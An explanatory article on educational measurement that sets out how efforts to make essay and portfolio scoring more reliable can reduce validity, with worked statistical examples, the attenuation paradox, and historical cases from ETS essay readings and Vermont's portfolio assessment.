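# The tension between scoring reliability and validity in performance assessment

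## What reliability and validity mean when people score performances

In a performance assessment, someone judges a product or activity, such as an essay, a portfolio of school work, or a trainee doctor's interview with a patient. A machine can use an answer key to score a multiple-choice test the same way every time, but an essay has no key, so its score depends partly on who reads it. Test developers try to reduce that dependence, often by telling scorers more exactly what to look at. Critics object that such instructions can leave out much of what made the essay worth assigning.

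Two examiners might score the same essay on a scale from 1 to 6. The first gives it a 5 because the argument is original, and the second gives it a 3 because the paragraphs are in no sensible order. Nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the gap is an error or information about the essay. Perhaps the second examiner was on her eightieth script of the day and would have given it a 4 that morning. Or both examiners may have read the essay correctly, and their scores differ because it is strong in one respect and weak in another.

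The construct is the quality that the scores should reflect, in this case writing ability. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that would recur if somebody repeated the testing or the scoring. Inter-rater agreement, a narrower concept, is the extent to which different scorers give the same performance the same score. Validity is how well the evidence supports the intended interpretation and use of the scores. Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (*American Psychologist*, 1995) that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself. The same essay scores might be a sound basis for deciding who needs a remedial writing course but a poor one for choosing a newspaper editor.

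The form of the scoring guide also affects whether examiners agree. In holistic scoring, the examiner gives one score for the whole performance. With an analytic rubric, she rates listed criteria separately and a fixed rule combines the ratings. Suppose both examiners would rate the essay 6 for argument and 2 for organisation. Scoring holistically, the first gives it 5 because she weights argument three times as heavily as organisation, and the second gives it 3 because she does the reverse. An analytic rubric with equal weights gives 4 from both. They now agree perfectly without either changing her mind, because whoever wrote the rubric set the weights. Whether 4 is the better score depends on whether equal weights suit the construct. Messick uses the psychologist Jane Loevinger's term "structural fidelity" for the principle that the rule for combining the parts should match what researchers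 know about how the parts combine in the ability itself.

### Correlation, agreement and chance

There are two common ways to compare raters, and they can give opposite answers. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, a chapter in the fifth edition of the handbook *Educational Measurement*, describe one that compares how the raters rank the responses, usually with a correlation, and one that counts how often the actual scores match. Here are five invented essays:

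| Essay | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 3 |
| Q | 4 | 5 |
| R | 1 | 2 |
| S | 5 | 6 |
| T | 3 | 4 |

The two raters' scores have a correlation of 1.0, but the raters never agree, because rater B scores every essay one point higher. This difference does no harm if a prize committee wants the best two essays and both raters read all of them. But if the pass mark is 4, rater A passes two candidates and rater B passes three, so whether the writer of essay T passes depends on which rater scores it. Lee and Harris therefore distinguish relative error, which matters for ranking people, from absolute error, which matters for judging them against a fixed standard.

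Raw agreement misleads in the other direction when most performances get the same score. Suppose two examiners watch the same 20 trainee doctors and each fails exactly one, but not the same one. They agree on 18 of the 20, or 90%. Yet if each had failed one trainee in twenty by drawing lots, the expected agreement would have been 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

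kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.900 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05. The examiners disagreed completely about which trainee should fail, the only question that mattered. Kappa also needs to be interpreted with care, because with so few failures it depends on one or two trainees. If both examiners had failed the same trainee, it would have been 1.

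### True scores, error and what counts as a repetition

Classical test theory, the oldest mathematical account of these matters, starts from one equation:

X = T + E

X is the score a person actually gets, T is the "true score" and E is error. Despite its name, the true score need not be correct. It is the average score the person would get if the measurement were repeated endlessly. Ennis (1999), in *Test Reliability*, gives the example of a bathroom scale that always reads ten pounds light, which makes no error in this technical sense. Ennis, a philosopher of education, wanted testers to say "consistency" instead of "reliability", because parents and legislators take "reliable" to mean "trustworthy".

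The theory assumes that errors average zero and are uncorrelated with true scores. The variance of observed scores (their average squared distance from the mean) is then the variance of true scores plus the variance of errors. Reliability is the variance of true scores divided by the variance of observed scores. Under the same assumptions, this ratio equals the squared correlation between observed and true scores.

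Reliability depends on what counts as repeating the measurement, and Lee and Harris insist that no definition of a repetition is universally correct. The investigator chooses one based on what the scores are for, and the choice can greatly affect the result. Suppose many pupils each write one essay for one reader, and the variance of their scores is 100 units. Fifty units come from lasting differences in writing ability, 30 from the topic suiting some pupils better than others, and 20 from the readers' tastes, which favour some pupils' writing over others'. If new readers score the same essays, 80 of the 100 units recur, and the reliability is 0.80. If the pupils write on a new topic for new readers, only 50 recur, and the reliability is 0.50.

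A third option, which applies to the two examiners, is to treat the present readers as fixed, meaning that no other readers are of interest. A reader's taste then counts as part of the true score, so the 20 units count as true score instead of error. With a new topic and the same readers, the reliability is 0.70. The investigator therefore has to decide whether a disagreement is error before computing reliability, because the classical method can't settle that question. Lee and Harris warn against fixing the raters just to get a higher number, since it makes no sense if other people will score future candidates.

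### The ceiling on validity

Unreliable scores cannot correlate strongly with anything else. Let C be any outside criterion, such as marks in a later writing course, and assume that the errors in X have no correlation with C. Whatever X shares with C must then come through T, and a line of algebra gives:

correlation(X, C) = correlation(T, C) × √reliability

No correlation exceeds 1, so the correlation between the score and any criterion is at most the square root of the score's reliability. At a reliability of 0.50, the ceiling is about 0.71. This ceiling depends on the assumption that errors in the score are unrelated to errors in the criterion. If the same reader also awards the later course marks, her quirks affect both, and the correlation can rise above the ceiling without the scores being any better.

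The usual remedy is to average several raters. If r is the reliability of one rater's scores, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k comparable raters:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.50 and four raters, the reliability of their combined score is 2 / 2.5 = 0.80, and the ceiling on validity rises from 0.71 to 0.89. Each further rater adds less than the one before.

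Extra raters reduce only the error that comes from raters. In the example of the pupils, using four readers instead of one cuts the error from readers' taste from 20 units to 5 but leaves the 30 units from topic unchanged. The reliability across topics rises only from 0.50 to 50/85, or 0.59. Four essays on four topics, each with its own reader, would raise it to 0.80 with the same number of readings per pupil. Lee and Harris report that variation between tasks or prompts is usually a larger source of error in such scores than raters are. High agreement between readers may therefore address only a rather small part of the error.

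Lee and Harris find little rationale for the minimum reliability values that some authors and agencies prescribe. They cite the measurement theorist Michael Kane's advice to ask how much error is acceptable for the decision at hand.

Reliability sets a ceiling on validity, which is the basis for the traditional rule that reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. Norris (1999), in *Trustworthiness and Consistency*, a reply to Ennis, argues in practical terms that reliability is necessary, since a test whose results change each time it is given cannot be trusted to show anything. Reliability is not sufficient because a measure can be consistently wrong, like a bathroom scale that shows the same incorrect weight every time. The education researcher Pamela Moss has challenged the claim that reliability is necessary, and test theorists have long known of an "attenuation paradox",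 in which raising reliability past a certain point lowers validity.

### Messick's two threats

Perfectly consistent scores can still be invalid, and Messick names two major threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that the assessment leaves out part of the construct, as when a writing test is scored on correct sentences but not on whether the argument is coherent. Construct-irrelevant variance means differences in scores that come from something other than the construct, such as handwriting or length. It can lower scores, as when a poor reader fails a science test because the questions are hard to read, or raise them, as when a musician happens to have practised the piece set for sight-reading. An assessment can have both problems.

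Messick describes this second kind of contamination as "excess reliable variance". Suppose that of 100 units of variance in one reader's essay scores, 40 reflect the quality of the writing, 10 reflect a liking for long essays that all readers share, and 50 are the reader's own noise. Assume too that length and quality are uncorrelated. The reliability is 0.50, because the readers have 50 units in common, and the correlation with quality is √0.40, or 0.63. Averaging four readers raises both the reliability and the correlation with quality to 0.80. As more readers are added, the reliability approaches 1, but the correlation with quality can't rise above 0.89, because averaging doesn't remove the shared liking for length. Every reliability coefficient includes this shared preference in true-score variance.

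It is hard to list the irrelevant influences on scores and train raters to ignore them, because what counts as irrelevant is, as Messick concedes, "a tricky and contentious issue", above all in performance assessment, where the constructs are broad. For example, skill in explaining mathematics seems irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of "mathematical power" as the American mathematics teachers' council defined it in 1989. Two raters who disagree over a correct but badly explained proof may be disagreeing about which of these constructs they are scoring, and they can't resolve that by calculating an agreement statistic.

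### Ways to raise agreement

Of the ways to raise reliability, adding raters changes the construct least. It makes the average score steadier without making any two raters agree more, and each rater can go on reading as before. But it costs money, and averaging dilutes a lone dissenter's score in the occasional case where that rater was right. Trying the test out on an unusually mixed group of candidates can also raise the reliability coefficient, without any change to the scoring. Lee and Harris point out that this improves the figure in the technical manual but not the reliability of later administrations.

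Rater training can raise or lower validity. Raters score sample papers, compare results and discuss the differences, and supervisors then monitor them for drift. Linn, Baker and Dunbar, in *Complex, Performance-Based Assessment*, treat training and calibration as a matter of fairness, because a score should reflect what the candidate can do and not the rater's biases. If training teaches raters to disregard handwriting, agreement and validity should both rise. If it teaches a rater to stop rewarding an unusual argument because her colleagues missed it, agreement rises but the scores no longer measure part of the construct. The agreement statistics look alike in both cases, so judging the effect on validity requires knowing what raters were taught to ignore.

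Tighter criteria carry more risk to validity. Raters can disagree about whether an essay "develops a convincing argument", but they will hardly ever differ over whether it "states a thesis in the first paragraph and gives three reasons". Precise wording loses nothing when the construct is that concrete, such as whether a trainee checked the patient's name. For writing ability, it makes the score depend more on following a formula, which candidates can learn. Linn and colleagues worried that 1990s writing tests might lead teachers to spend much of their time on brief compositions built to a pattern that earns high marks in a 20-minute sitting. They also complained that evaluators had overemphasised reliability at the expense of validity, and that complex tasks would always compare badly with standardised tests on reliability.

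The effect of simpler tasks on validity is hard to judge in general. A short, uniform task gives raters less to disagree about but may not require the planning or judgement that a long one does. However, a test can include more short tasks and so cover more of the construct. For this reason, Messick hesitates to call the choice between depth and breadth a trade-off between validity and reliability. He prefers to call it a trade-off between describing performance on one complex task validly and being able to generalise beyond that task.

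The last method is to drop whatever raters dispute. A test developer may delete a criterion on which raters keep disagreeing, or give it less weight than the criteria they score consistently. Testing programmes do something similar with individual scores. Lee and Harris explain that when two raters' scores are far apart, a more expert rater may also score the performance, and some programmes then discard the original score further from the expert's. This is sensible if the discarded score was a mistake, but less so if the performance was ambiguous, because the final record then doesn't show the ambiguity.

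Ennis saw a related habit among developers of written tests, who eliminate items that correlate poorly with the rest. He argued that this pushes tests towards measuring a single dimension, which makes them worse measures of a many-sided construct such as critical thinking. Norris replied that a test can easily measure several dimensions and still have high internal consistency (strong correlation among its items). Norris is right that this is possible, but the habit can still narrow what a test measures. If four criteria on a rubric concern correctness and one concerns originality, originality will probably correlate least with the others, and a developer who deletes the criterion with the weakest correlation will delete it first.

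## Why a more reliable score can be less valid

Deleting the originality criterion makes a rubric more consistent by changing what it measures. In the 1940s, test theorists found that a test could, in theory, become more reliable and less valid even while every item still measured exactly the intended ability. By validity they meant the correlation between the test score and the ability behind it, a narrower sense than Messick's. The result seemed to contradict one of the oldest formulas in the field, Charles Spearman's correction for attenuation. Nicewander (2017), in *Modifying Spearman’s Attenuation Equation to Yield Partial Corrections for Measurement Error*, explains that the correction estimates what a correlation would be if the measures contained no error. Error weakens correlations, so a test with less error should correlate better with everything, including ability.

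### The all-or-nothing test

In 1945 the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen worked out that a test of right-or-wrong items is most reliable when the items correlate highly with one another and are equally difficult, with about half the examinees getting each one right. Engelhard (1993), in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, quotes Gulliksen's warning that the search for maximum variance "cannot be pushed to extremes".

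Suppose a test has 100 such items. As the correlation between items rises, an examinee who gets one item right becomes more likely to get the others right. When the correlation reaches 1, anyone who passes one item passes them all, so half the examinees score 100 and the other half score zero. A second test of the same kind would give each examinee the same score again, so the reliability is 1. But the scores no longer separate the best examinee from one who is barely above the middle. Gulliksen thought it obvious that nobody would want such scores, but he could find no reason in classical test theory to reject them.

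The loss is easy to calculate if ability has a normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the test splits the examinees at the median. Recode the two scores as +1 and −1, which leaves the correlation unchanged. The recoded score also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its correlation with ability is just the average of ability times score. Above the median this product is the person's ability, and below the median it is the ability with its sign reversed. In both cases it is the person's distance from the mean, and for a normal distribution the average distance is:

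correlation(score, ability) = average of |ability| = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

This is consistent with the rule that validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability. The rule only sets a maximum, which is 1 here, and validity does not necessarily rise when that maximum does.

Validity starts to fall well before the extreme case. Tucker (1946), in *Maximum validity of a test with equivalent items*, calculated that a 100-item test correlates best with true scores when the correlation between items is below 0.3. The table below shows how validity changes as the correlation between items increases. Its figures come from applying the formulas in Lord (1952), *A Theory of Test Scores*, to 100 interchangeable items, each passed by half the examinees.

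| Correlation between items | Reliability | Ceiling (√reliability) | Correlation of score with ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.799 | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| 0.13 | 0.936 | 0.968 | 0.964 |
| 0.23 | 0.967 | 0.983 | 0.973 |
| 0.33 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| 0.59 | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.926 |
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.798 |

At first, the score correlates with ability as strongly as its reliability allows. After the third row, reliability keeps rising but the correlation with ability falls. By the last row, the test measures ability less well than the one in the first row, whose reliability is only 0.80.

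Jane Loevinger named this the attenuation paradox in 1954. She thought the most basic concept in psychometrics should be a property where more is always better, and she concluded that "Reliability is paradoxical." She also noted that Gulliksen, who seems to have discovered the problem, left it out of his 1950 textbook. Engelhard, in *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, complains that later textbooks left it out too. Tucker had accepted the mathematics but cautiously concluded that, in practice, "It is safer for the reliabilities to be too high."

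### How much of the paradox survives

An ordinary correlation measures how well a straight line fits the data. Frederic Lord, of the Educational Testing Service, thought this was much of the reason a more reliable score can correlate less with ability. When the items correlate very highly, people of low ability score near zero, scores rise steeply around the median, and people of high ability score near 100. A straight line fits this pattern badly, even though ability predicts the score almost exactly. In his 1952 monograph, Lord therefore also considers a curvilinear correlation, which measures how closely the scores cluster around the best-fitting curve. When the curve predicts score from ability, this coefficient equals the square root of the reliability. The third column of the table shows it rising all the way to 1.

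That doesn't resolve the paradox, because test users need to infer abilities from scores, not predict scores from abilities. On the all-or-nothing test, they can infer from a score of 100 only that the person is above the median, and no curve can extract more from two possible scores. The curvilinear correlation for predicting ability from score is still 0.80. Lord reached a similar conclusion in his reply to Loevinger, *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"* (1954). He insisted on a curvilinear coefficient, and found that with it the region in which validity falls as reliability rises gets smaller but doesn't disappear.

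He also thought that people greatly overestimated how often the paradox occurs in real aptitude and achievement tests, and the table supports this. In the model behind it, a correlation of 0.33 between items means that each item's underlying correlation with ability is 0.707. Lord observed that items seldom correlate with ability that strongly, yet even at that point validity is only 0.005 below its peak. The effect is larger when the items are much too hard or too easy for the group, but for an ordinary test of moderately related items, raising reliability will nearly always raise validity too.

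The spread of ability in the group tested, as well as the choice of items, can make a more reliable score less valid. Linacre (1996), in *True-Score Reliability or Rasch Validity?*, simulated giving a test of 40 right-or-wrong items to 1,000 samples of 114 people. Abilities were almost identical in some samples and extremely spread out in others. Reliability rose steadily with the spread. Validity rose with it at first, then levelled off and fell, because the same 41 possible scores had to cover a wider and wider range of abilities. This is more serious than the usual problem with trying out a test on an unusually mixed group, because the reliability coefficient may go up while the scores get worse at locating people within that group.

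Lord replied in part that any single validity coefficient averages over examinees whom the test measures well and examinees whom it measures badly. He preferred to ask how well the test discriminates at the point where someone has to make a decision. If a college wants to admit exactly the top half of its applicants, the all-or-nothing test makes no mistakes, despite its correlation of 0.80. But if the college has one scholarship to award among 100 applicants, the same test leaves 50 tied for first place. For the scholarship, Lord's monograph recommends items that the two ablest candidates would get right about half the time.

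The remedy for the paradox is to vary the difficulty of the items. Suppose five items depend perfectly on ability, and one-sixth of the examinees pass the hardest, two-sixths the next, and so on up to five-sixths. The test then sorts people into six equal groups, and its score correlates 0.95 with a normally distributed ability. With a hundred perfect items of equal difficulty, the correlation is only 0.80, because every item divides the examinees at the same point.

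Essay scoring can lose information in the same way, even when the examiners judge well. If they often disagree over whether a script deserves a 4 or a 5, the school can replace the six-point scale with pass and fail. The examiners will then disagree less often, since many of their disagreements were between scores on the same side of the pass mark. But if half the scripts pass and quality is normally distributed, the correlation between the new scores and quality can't exceed 0.80, even if the examiners always agree. Three bands with equal numbers of scripts would raise that limit to 0.89.

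### When standardizing changes the target

In all of these cases, the test still measures the intended ability but records it with too few distinct scores. A scoring guide that limits raters to what they can agree on can instead produce a finely graded score that rises in a straight line with a quality other than the intended one. Spreading out the difficulties won't help, because the score leaves out part of the construct.

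The habit that Ennis criticised in test developers is also common among questionnaire developers. *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions* objects that they often choose items by whether deleting them raises Cronbach's alpha, an estimate of reliability based on how strongly the items correlate with each other. *Testing and Validating Green Dental Laboratory ‘Knowledge, Attitude, and Practice’ (KAP) Scale* provides a small recent example. The scale's developers removed four attitude items whose correlations with the total were between 0.11 and 0.44, while the other attitude items all had correlations above 0.8. The remaining scale had an alpha of 0.984. The developers attributed the low correlations to the items' negative wording, but these were also the items about the cost and inconvenience of green practice, and the developers acknowledge that removing them narrowed what the scale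 covers. We can't tell from alpha whether removing the items eliminated an effect of their wording or stopped the scale from measuring part of people's attitude.

Alpha also makes some conflicts between reliability and validity look worse than they are, because it is only a lower bound on reliability. *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires* points out that strongly correlated items raise alpha, whereas items that each contribute something new are better for predicting an outside criterion. Good prediction also needs high reliability, because reliability limits validity, but a questionnaire with varied items can have a modest alpha and still give people much the same scores when they take it again.

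With raters, the size of the loss depends on how the part that the guide covers relates to the part it leaves out. A small invented example makes this exact. Suppose the quality of an essay is the sum of two equally important components:

quality = A + B

A stands for the qualities a rubric can spell out, such as correct citations and a stated thesis, and B for those it can't, such as the strength of the argument. Each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is ρ (rho). A checklist scores only A, with a reliability of 0.95. A holistic rater responds to A and B in the right proportions but much less consistently, with a reliability of 0.60.

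To find the checklist's validity, start with a perfect measure of A. The variance of quality is 1 + 1 + 2ρ, or 2(1 + ρ), and the covariance of A with quality is 1 + ρ. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives:

correlation(A, quality) = (1 + ρ) / √(2(1 + ρ)) = √((1 + ρ)/2)

The checklist measures A with a reliability of 0.95, so its validity is the correlation between A and quality multiplied by √0.95. The holistic rater's scores have a reliability of only 0.60, but her true score is quality, so their validity is √0.60, or 0.77. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging the scores of three such raters raises the reliability to 1.8/2.2, or 0.82, and the validity, which is the square root of the reliability, to 0.90.

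| Scoring method | Reliability | Validity if ρ = 0 | Validity if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist, A only | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| One holistic rater | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Three holistic raters, averaged | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If A and B are unrelated, the checklist is the worst of the three methods, though it is by far the most reliable. Making it more reliable would not help much, since even a perfectly reliable checklist would reach only 0.71. If A and B correlate at 0.8, the checklist outperforms even the three raters, because candidates who cite correctly mostly argue well too, and the checklist captures most of B without anyone having to judge it.

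Holistic scoring wins when its reliability exceeds the break-even value:

break-even reliability = 0.95 × (1 + ρ)/2

This is 0.475 when ρ is 0 and 0.855 when ρ is 0.8. A single rater with a reliability of 0.60 is therefore the better choice only if ρ is below about 0.26, while three raters are better if it is below about 0.72. So a holistic rater may be right about what matters and still give less valid scores than a checklist that ignores half of it, because her scores are so noisy.

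An investigator cannot calculate ρ from an agreement statistic, but could estimate it by having many people score a sample of essays holistically and comparing their average with the checklist score. The estimate may become inaccurate once candidates know what is on the checklist, because they can then practise A and neglect B, much as Linn and colleagues feared that pupils would learn to write essays to a pattern. If ρ fell from 0.8 to 0.2 as a result, the checklist's validity would fall from 0.92 to 0.75, but its reliability might not change.

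The checklist's advantage over three raters also depends on the table's assumption that a rater's reliability is 0.60 in both columns. Essays differ more in overall quality when A and B go together, so keeping her reliability at 0.60 requires larger errors in the second column. If her errors stayed the same size, her reliability would rise to 0.73 and three raters would reach a validity of 0.94, slightly above the checklist's. One rater alone would reach 0.85, which is still below the checklist's.

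A school can also combine the two methods. When ρ is 0 and the two scores' errors are unrelated, adding the checklist score to one holistic rater's score gives a validity of 0.84, higher than that of either score alone. The checklist measures A consistently, while the rater's score adds information about B, which the checklist doesn't measure.

The holistic figures assume that each rater's errors are independent of the essay's true quality and of the other raters' errors. If the raters make the same mistakes, averaging their scores helps less than the table suggests. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026) compares 889 datasets and finds that lengthening a test yields roughly half the gain in reliability that the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. Because the paper compares different instruments, and the extra items bring in mixed content, this result is only a loose guide to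 the effect of adding raters.

A bias that all the raters share, such as the liking for long essays in the earlier example, does not show in the reliability figures. Sijtsma (2009), in *Correcting Fallacies in Validity, Reliability, and Classification*, asks whether an account of reliability should separate such unwanted parts of a score from the wanted ones. Suppose that 10 of every 100 units of variance in a holistic rater's scores come from this bias, 50 from quality and 40 from her own noise, with length again unrelated to quality. Reliability stays at 0.60 for one rater and 0.82 for three. But validity falls from 0.77 to 0.71 for one rater, barely above the checklist's when ρ is 0, and from 0.90 to 0.83 for three. If the shared bias were 13 units and quality 47, the single rater's scores would be less valid than the checklist's, even though the checklist omits half of what makes a good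 essay.

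## How agreement was raised in ETS essay readings and Vermont's portfolios

The single holistic rater in the invented example has a reliability of 0.60. Real readers without instructions can do much worse, as Diederich, French and Carlton found in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961). They worked for the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that ran the College Board's admissions tests. They gave 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability to 53 distinguished readers: college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The readers could award any of nine grades. The researchers set no common criteria because they wanted to see how opinions differ in what they called "uncontrolled grading".

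Every paper received at least five of the nine possible grades, and 94% received at least seven. The median correlation between readers was 0.31.

The spread of grades makes the readers' disagreement look worse than it was, because the spread tends to widen as more people read each paper. Suppose grades have a standard deviation of two points and any two readers' grades correlate at 0.70, which would be good for essays. The grades that 53 readers gave one paper would still typically span about six of the nine grades. At a correlation of 0.31, they would span about eight, much as they did in the study.

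The correlation is the better guide, and it is low. If one reader's grades have a reliability of 0.31, no criterion can be expected to correlate with them above 0.56. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging the grades of nine readers would give a reliability of 0.80. The average of all 53 would have a reliability of 0.96, so a second group of 53 similar readers would put the papers in almost the same order, even though individual readers barely agreed with one another.

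### Noise or schools of thought

Diederich and colleagues attributed more than half of the variability in grades to random error or readers' idiosyncratic preferences. They looked for a pattern in the rest using factor analysis, which explains a large table of correlations by a few underlying dimensions. The correlations are usually between tests, but here they were between readers. The analysis puts several readers on a common factor when they agree with one another more than the general level of agreement would predict.

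The researchers found five of these factors, which they called "schools of thought". In their annotated bibliography, *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*, Haswell and Elliot (2019) list the factors as ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording, and say the model came from the readers' own comments on the papers. Sixteen of the 53 readers loaded on the first factor, more than on any other.

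On one interpretation, the readers shared a standard that noise concealed, and training should remove the noise. Diederich and colleagues found a substantial core of agreement on the papers' general merit. Haswell and Elliot point to a table of correlations between the factors in the report's appendix. A factor analysis of that table would give only one further factor, which they regard as the holistic score, "empirically verified". An earlier ETS study, Torgerson and Green's *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (1950), compared 20 readers of 38 essays and also found a large general factor, plus three weak group factors that might have been due to chance.

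The other interpretation is that the schools of thought disagree about what good writing is, so training readers to agree means taking sides. The writing scholar Bob Broad, for instance, accuses the 1961 researchers of setting out to simplify and standardise evaluation. Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, thinks this misjudges Diederich, who later built a scale on the five factors and offered it as a "common vocabulary" to help teachers resolve their differences.

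A general factor doesn't prove that readers share a standard, because it can arise among readers who disagree completely about what counts. Suppose one reader grades only ideas and another only mechanics, both without error. If students with better ideas also tend to write cleaner sentences, and the two qualities correlate at 0.6, the readers' grades will also correlate at 0.6. The readers agree because the two qualities tend to occur in the same students, not because they share a standard. The choice of reader would make little difference for most papers, but a large one for a student with strong ideas and bad spelling.

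Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, which is some evidence against the idea that each profession has its own school of thought about writing. If the lawyers had shared a standard, they should have agreed best with other lawyers. The English teachers may simply have graded more consistently, which would raise their correlations with everyone. Schools could still exist across professions, however, and some of what the researchers grouped with error may have been consistent personal preference, such as always rewarding wit. To separate such preferences from error, the same readers would have to grade the same papers again.

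### Controlled holistic scoring

Diederich had begun using a remedy for such disagreement at the University of Chicago in 1943. As Haswell and Elliot describe it, all the readers first marked the same four or five papers and compared results. Two readers then scored each examination paper independently. If they differed, they reread it together, explained their marks and settled on a "reasoned compromise". Diederich expected about one paper in ten or twelve to need this. He wanted readers to look for the same things to protect students from "individual quirks of judgment".

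ETS and the College Board turned the idea into a routine, which spread through the scoring of Advanced Placement essays. O'Neill (2024), in *Reframing Reliability for Writing Assessment*, describes a scoring session. Readers discuss anchor papers, which are real essays that illustrate each point on the scale, and then score practice essays until they apply the scoring guide consistently. Two readers then score each live essay without seeing each other's score, while the organisers keep records and check agreement. When the two scores are too far apart, a third reader usually decides.

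The size of the job explains much of the appeal. *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963* (Coffman, McConville and Myers, 1964) describes a reading in which 145 people read about 80,000 twenty-minute essays in the week after the test. That is more than 550 essays per reader, even if each essay was read only once. Having nine readers score every essay, as the figure of 0.31 would require, would have been impractical.

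Anchor papers restrict readers less than a checklist does, because readers still compare one whole essay with another. How much the anchors narrow the construct depends on which essays the organisers choose. If the top-scoring anchors include a witty essay and a solemn one, readers learn that both can earn full marks. If they all state their thesis in the first paragraph, readers may learn to reward essays for doing so.

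Bringing in a third reader to resolve differences can raise the agreement statistic without readers agreeing more. O'Neill reports that the writing researchers Roger Cherry and Paul Meyer recommended in 1993 that programmes stop this practice, since reliability formulas are very sensitive to it even when it affects few scores. Suppose three readers assign scores at random from a normal distribution, and the programme keeps the two closest scores for each essay. Those scores will correlate at about 0.76, although they contain no information about the essays. Real programmes call in a third reader only for the worst disagreements, so the inflation is smaller. A third reading may well make the candidate's final score more accurate, but reliability should still be calculated from the first two readings, before anyone adjusts them.

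Cherry and Meyer found a similar inflation where researchers had taken reliability rates from practice sessions instead of live scoring.

### A test of holistic scores against more writing

In the early 1950s ETS had evidence that essays might not be worth this effort. Huddleston (1952), in *Measurement of Writing Ability at the College-Entrance Level*, concluded that measurable "ability to write" was no more than verbal ability. She could not show that essay questions measured anything else. Her result is hard to interpret unless the essays were scored reliably, because noise in the scores can hide a distinct writing ability.

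Fred Godshalk, Frances Swineford and William Coffman took up the question again in *The Measurement of Writing Ability*, a 1966 College Board monograph. They needed a criterion, a better measure of writing against which to judge the shorter tests. For this criterion, according to Haswell and Elliot, each student wrote five essays, and five readers scored each essay holistically on a scale with only three levels. Osmond Palmer, the examiner who had asked for this design, had stipulated that readers first discuss selected papers and reach a consensus on their ratings.

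The number of essays matters at least as much as the number of readers. In the earlier example of the pupils, five readers of a single essay would give a reliability across topics of only 0.60, while five essays with five separate readers each would give 0.88. Diederich had found the same difficulty at Chicago, where he thought essays on different topics would never correlate above 0.55. In a 1951 Scottish study, which Haswell and Elliot also summarise, Douglas Finlayson estimated the reliability of one essay scored by three examiners at 0.79, and of two essays at 0.88.

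A three-level scale loses less information than it appears to if several readers score each essay and sometimes disagree. Five readers who score an essay from 1 to 3 can produce any total from 5 to 15. If they always agreed, the only possible totals would be 5, 10 and 15. An essay on the border between two levels tends to split the readers, which puts its total between the totals for those levels.

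Godshalk and colleagues found that rapid holistic scoring was reliable. They also found that scores on a single essay added information about a student's wider writing that multiple-choice questions and interlinear exercises (in which candidates correct a faulty passage) missed. This counts against the belief that consistent scoring must remove what makes an essay worth assigning.

Haswell and Elliot, however, class the study as "pooled-rater" scoring, which adds up independent readings no matter how much they differ. They reserve "adjusted-rater" for scoring that uses detailed guides, thorough training and the resolution of differences. So the study shows that readers can produce reliable and informative scores after some discussion of sample papers, but it is weaker evidence about a programme that trains its readers intensively and overrules those who disagree.

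The criterion also came from the same kind of reading as the essay score it was meant to check. If all the readers favored long essays, that preference would have affected both scores and raised the correlation between them. Coffman (1966), in *On the Validity of Essay Tests of Achievement*, made the underlying assumption explicit. He argued that when the tasks on a test are a representative sample of the criterion performance, the correction for attenuation gives the test's validity. Validity is then the square root of reliability, which is true if the test is meant to measure the average score that such readers would give to all such essays. Someone who thinks the readers are wrong about good writing will not accept that average as the thing to measure.

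Cherry and Meyer also objected to how the study treated topics. Godshalk and colleagues counted differences in results across topics as unreliability, but Cherry and Meyer thought they raised a question of validity, because different writing tasks may call on different abilities. If a student argues well but tells stories badly, a high score on an argumentative essay and a low score on a narrative one can both be accurate. Whether the difference is error depends on whether the score is supposed to cover both kinds of writing.

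### Vermont's portfolios

ETS kept the tasks short and uniform, while Vermont tried to score work pupils had done in class over the year. It became the first state to base a statewide assessment partly on portfolios. In the mathematics version, described in ASCD's *The Promise of Portfolios*, each portfolio held 10 to 20 items, from which pupils and teachers chose five to seven "best pieces". Raters judged these on seven criteria, four for problem solving and three for mathematical communication. Pupils in grades 4 and 8 also took a uniform test with a timed writing sample and a set of mathematics problems.

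The state hired the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to evaluate the programme. Koretz, McCaffrey and colleagues (1993) found in *The Reliability of Scores From the 1992 Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program* that agreement between raters was low on average in mathematics and writing, though it varied with the grade and the criterion. Rothman (1992) described it as "very low" in a news report, *RAND Study Finds Serious Problems in Vt. Portfolio Program*. According to *‘Leading the Nation’--Where?*, a critical opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, RAND wrote that the state had to abandon most of its planned uses of the data.

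Vermont changed many features of the programme for 1992–93. Agreement then clearly improved in mathematics. The total score for a portfolio became moderately reliable, especially in grade 8, but scores on the separate criteria remained less so. *The Reliability of Mathematics Portfolio Scores* (Klein et al., 1995) describes agreement over the first two years as only moderate. In writing, reliability hardly improved and stayed well below that of mathematics. *RAND Urges Overhaul in Vt.'s Pioneering Writing Test* (Viadero, 1993) reported that RAND saw fundamental problems in how the state assessed writing.

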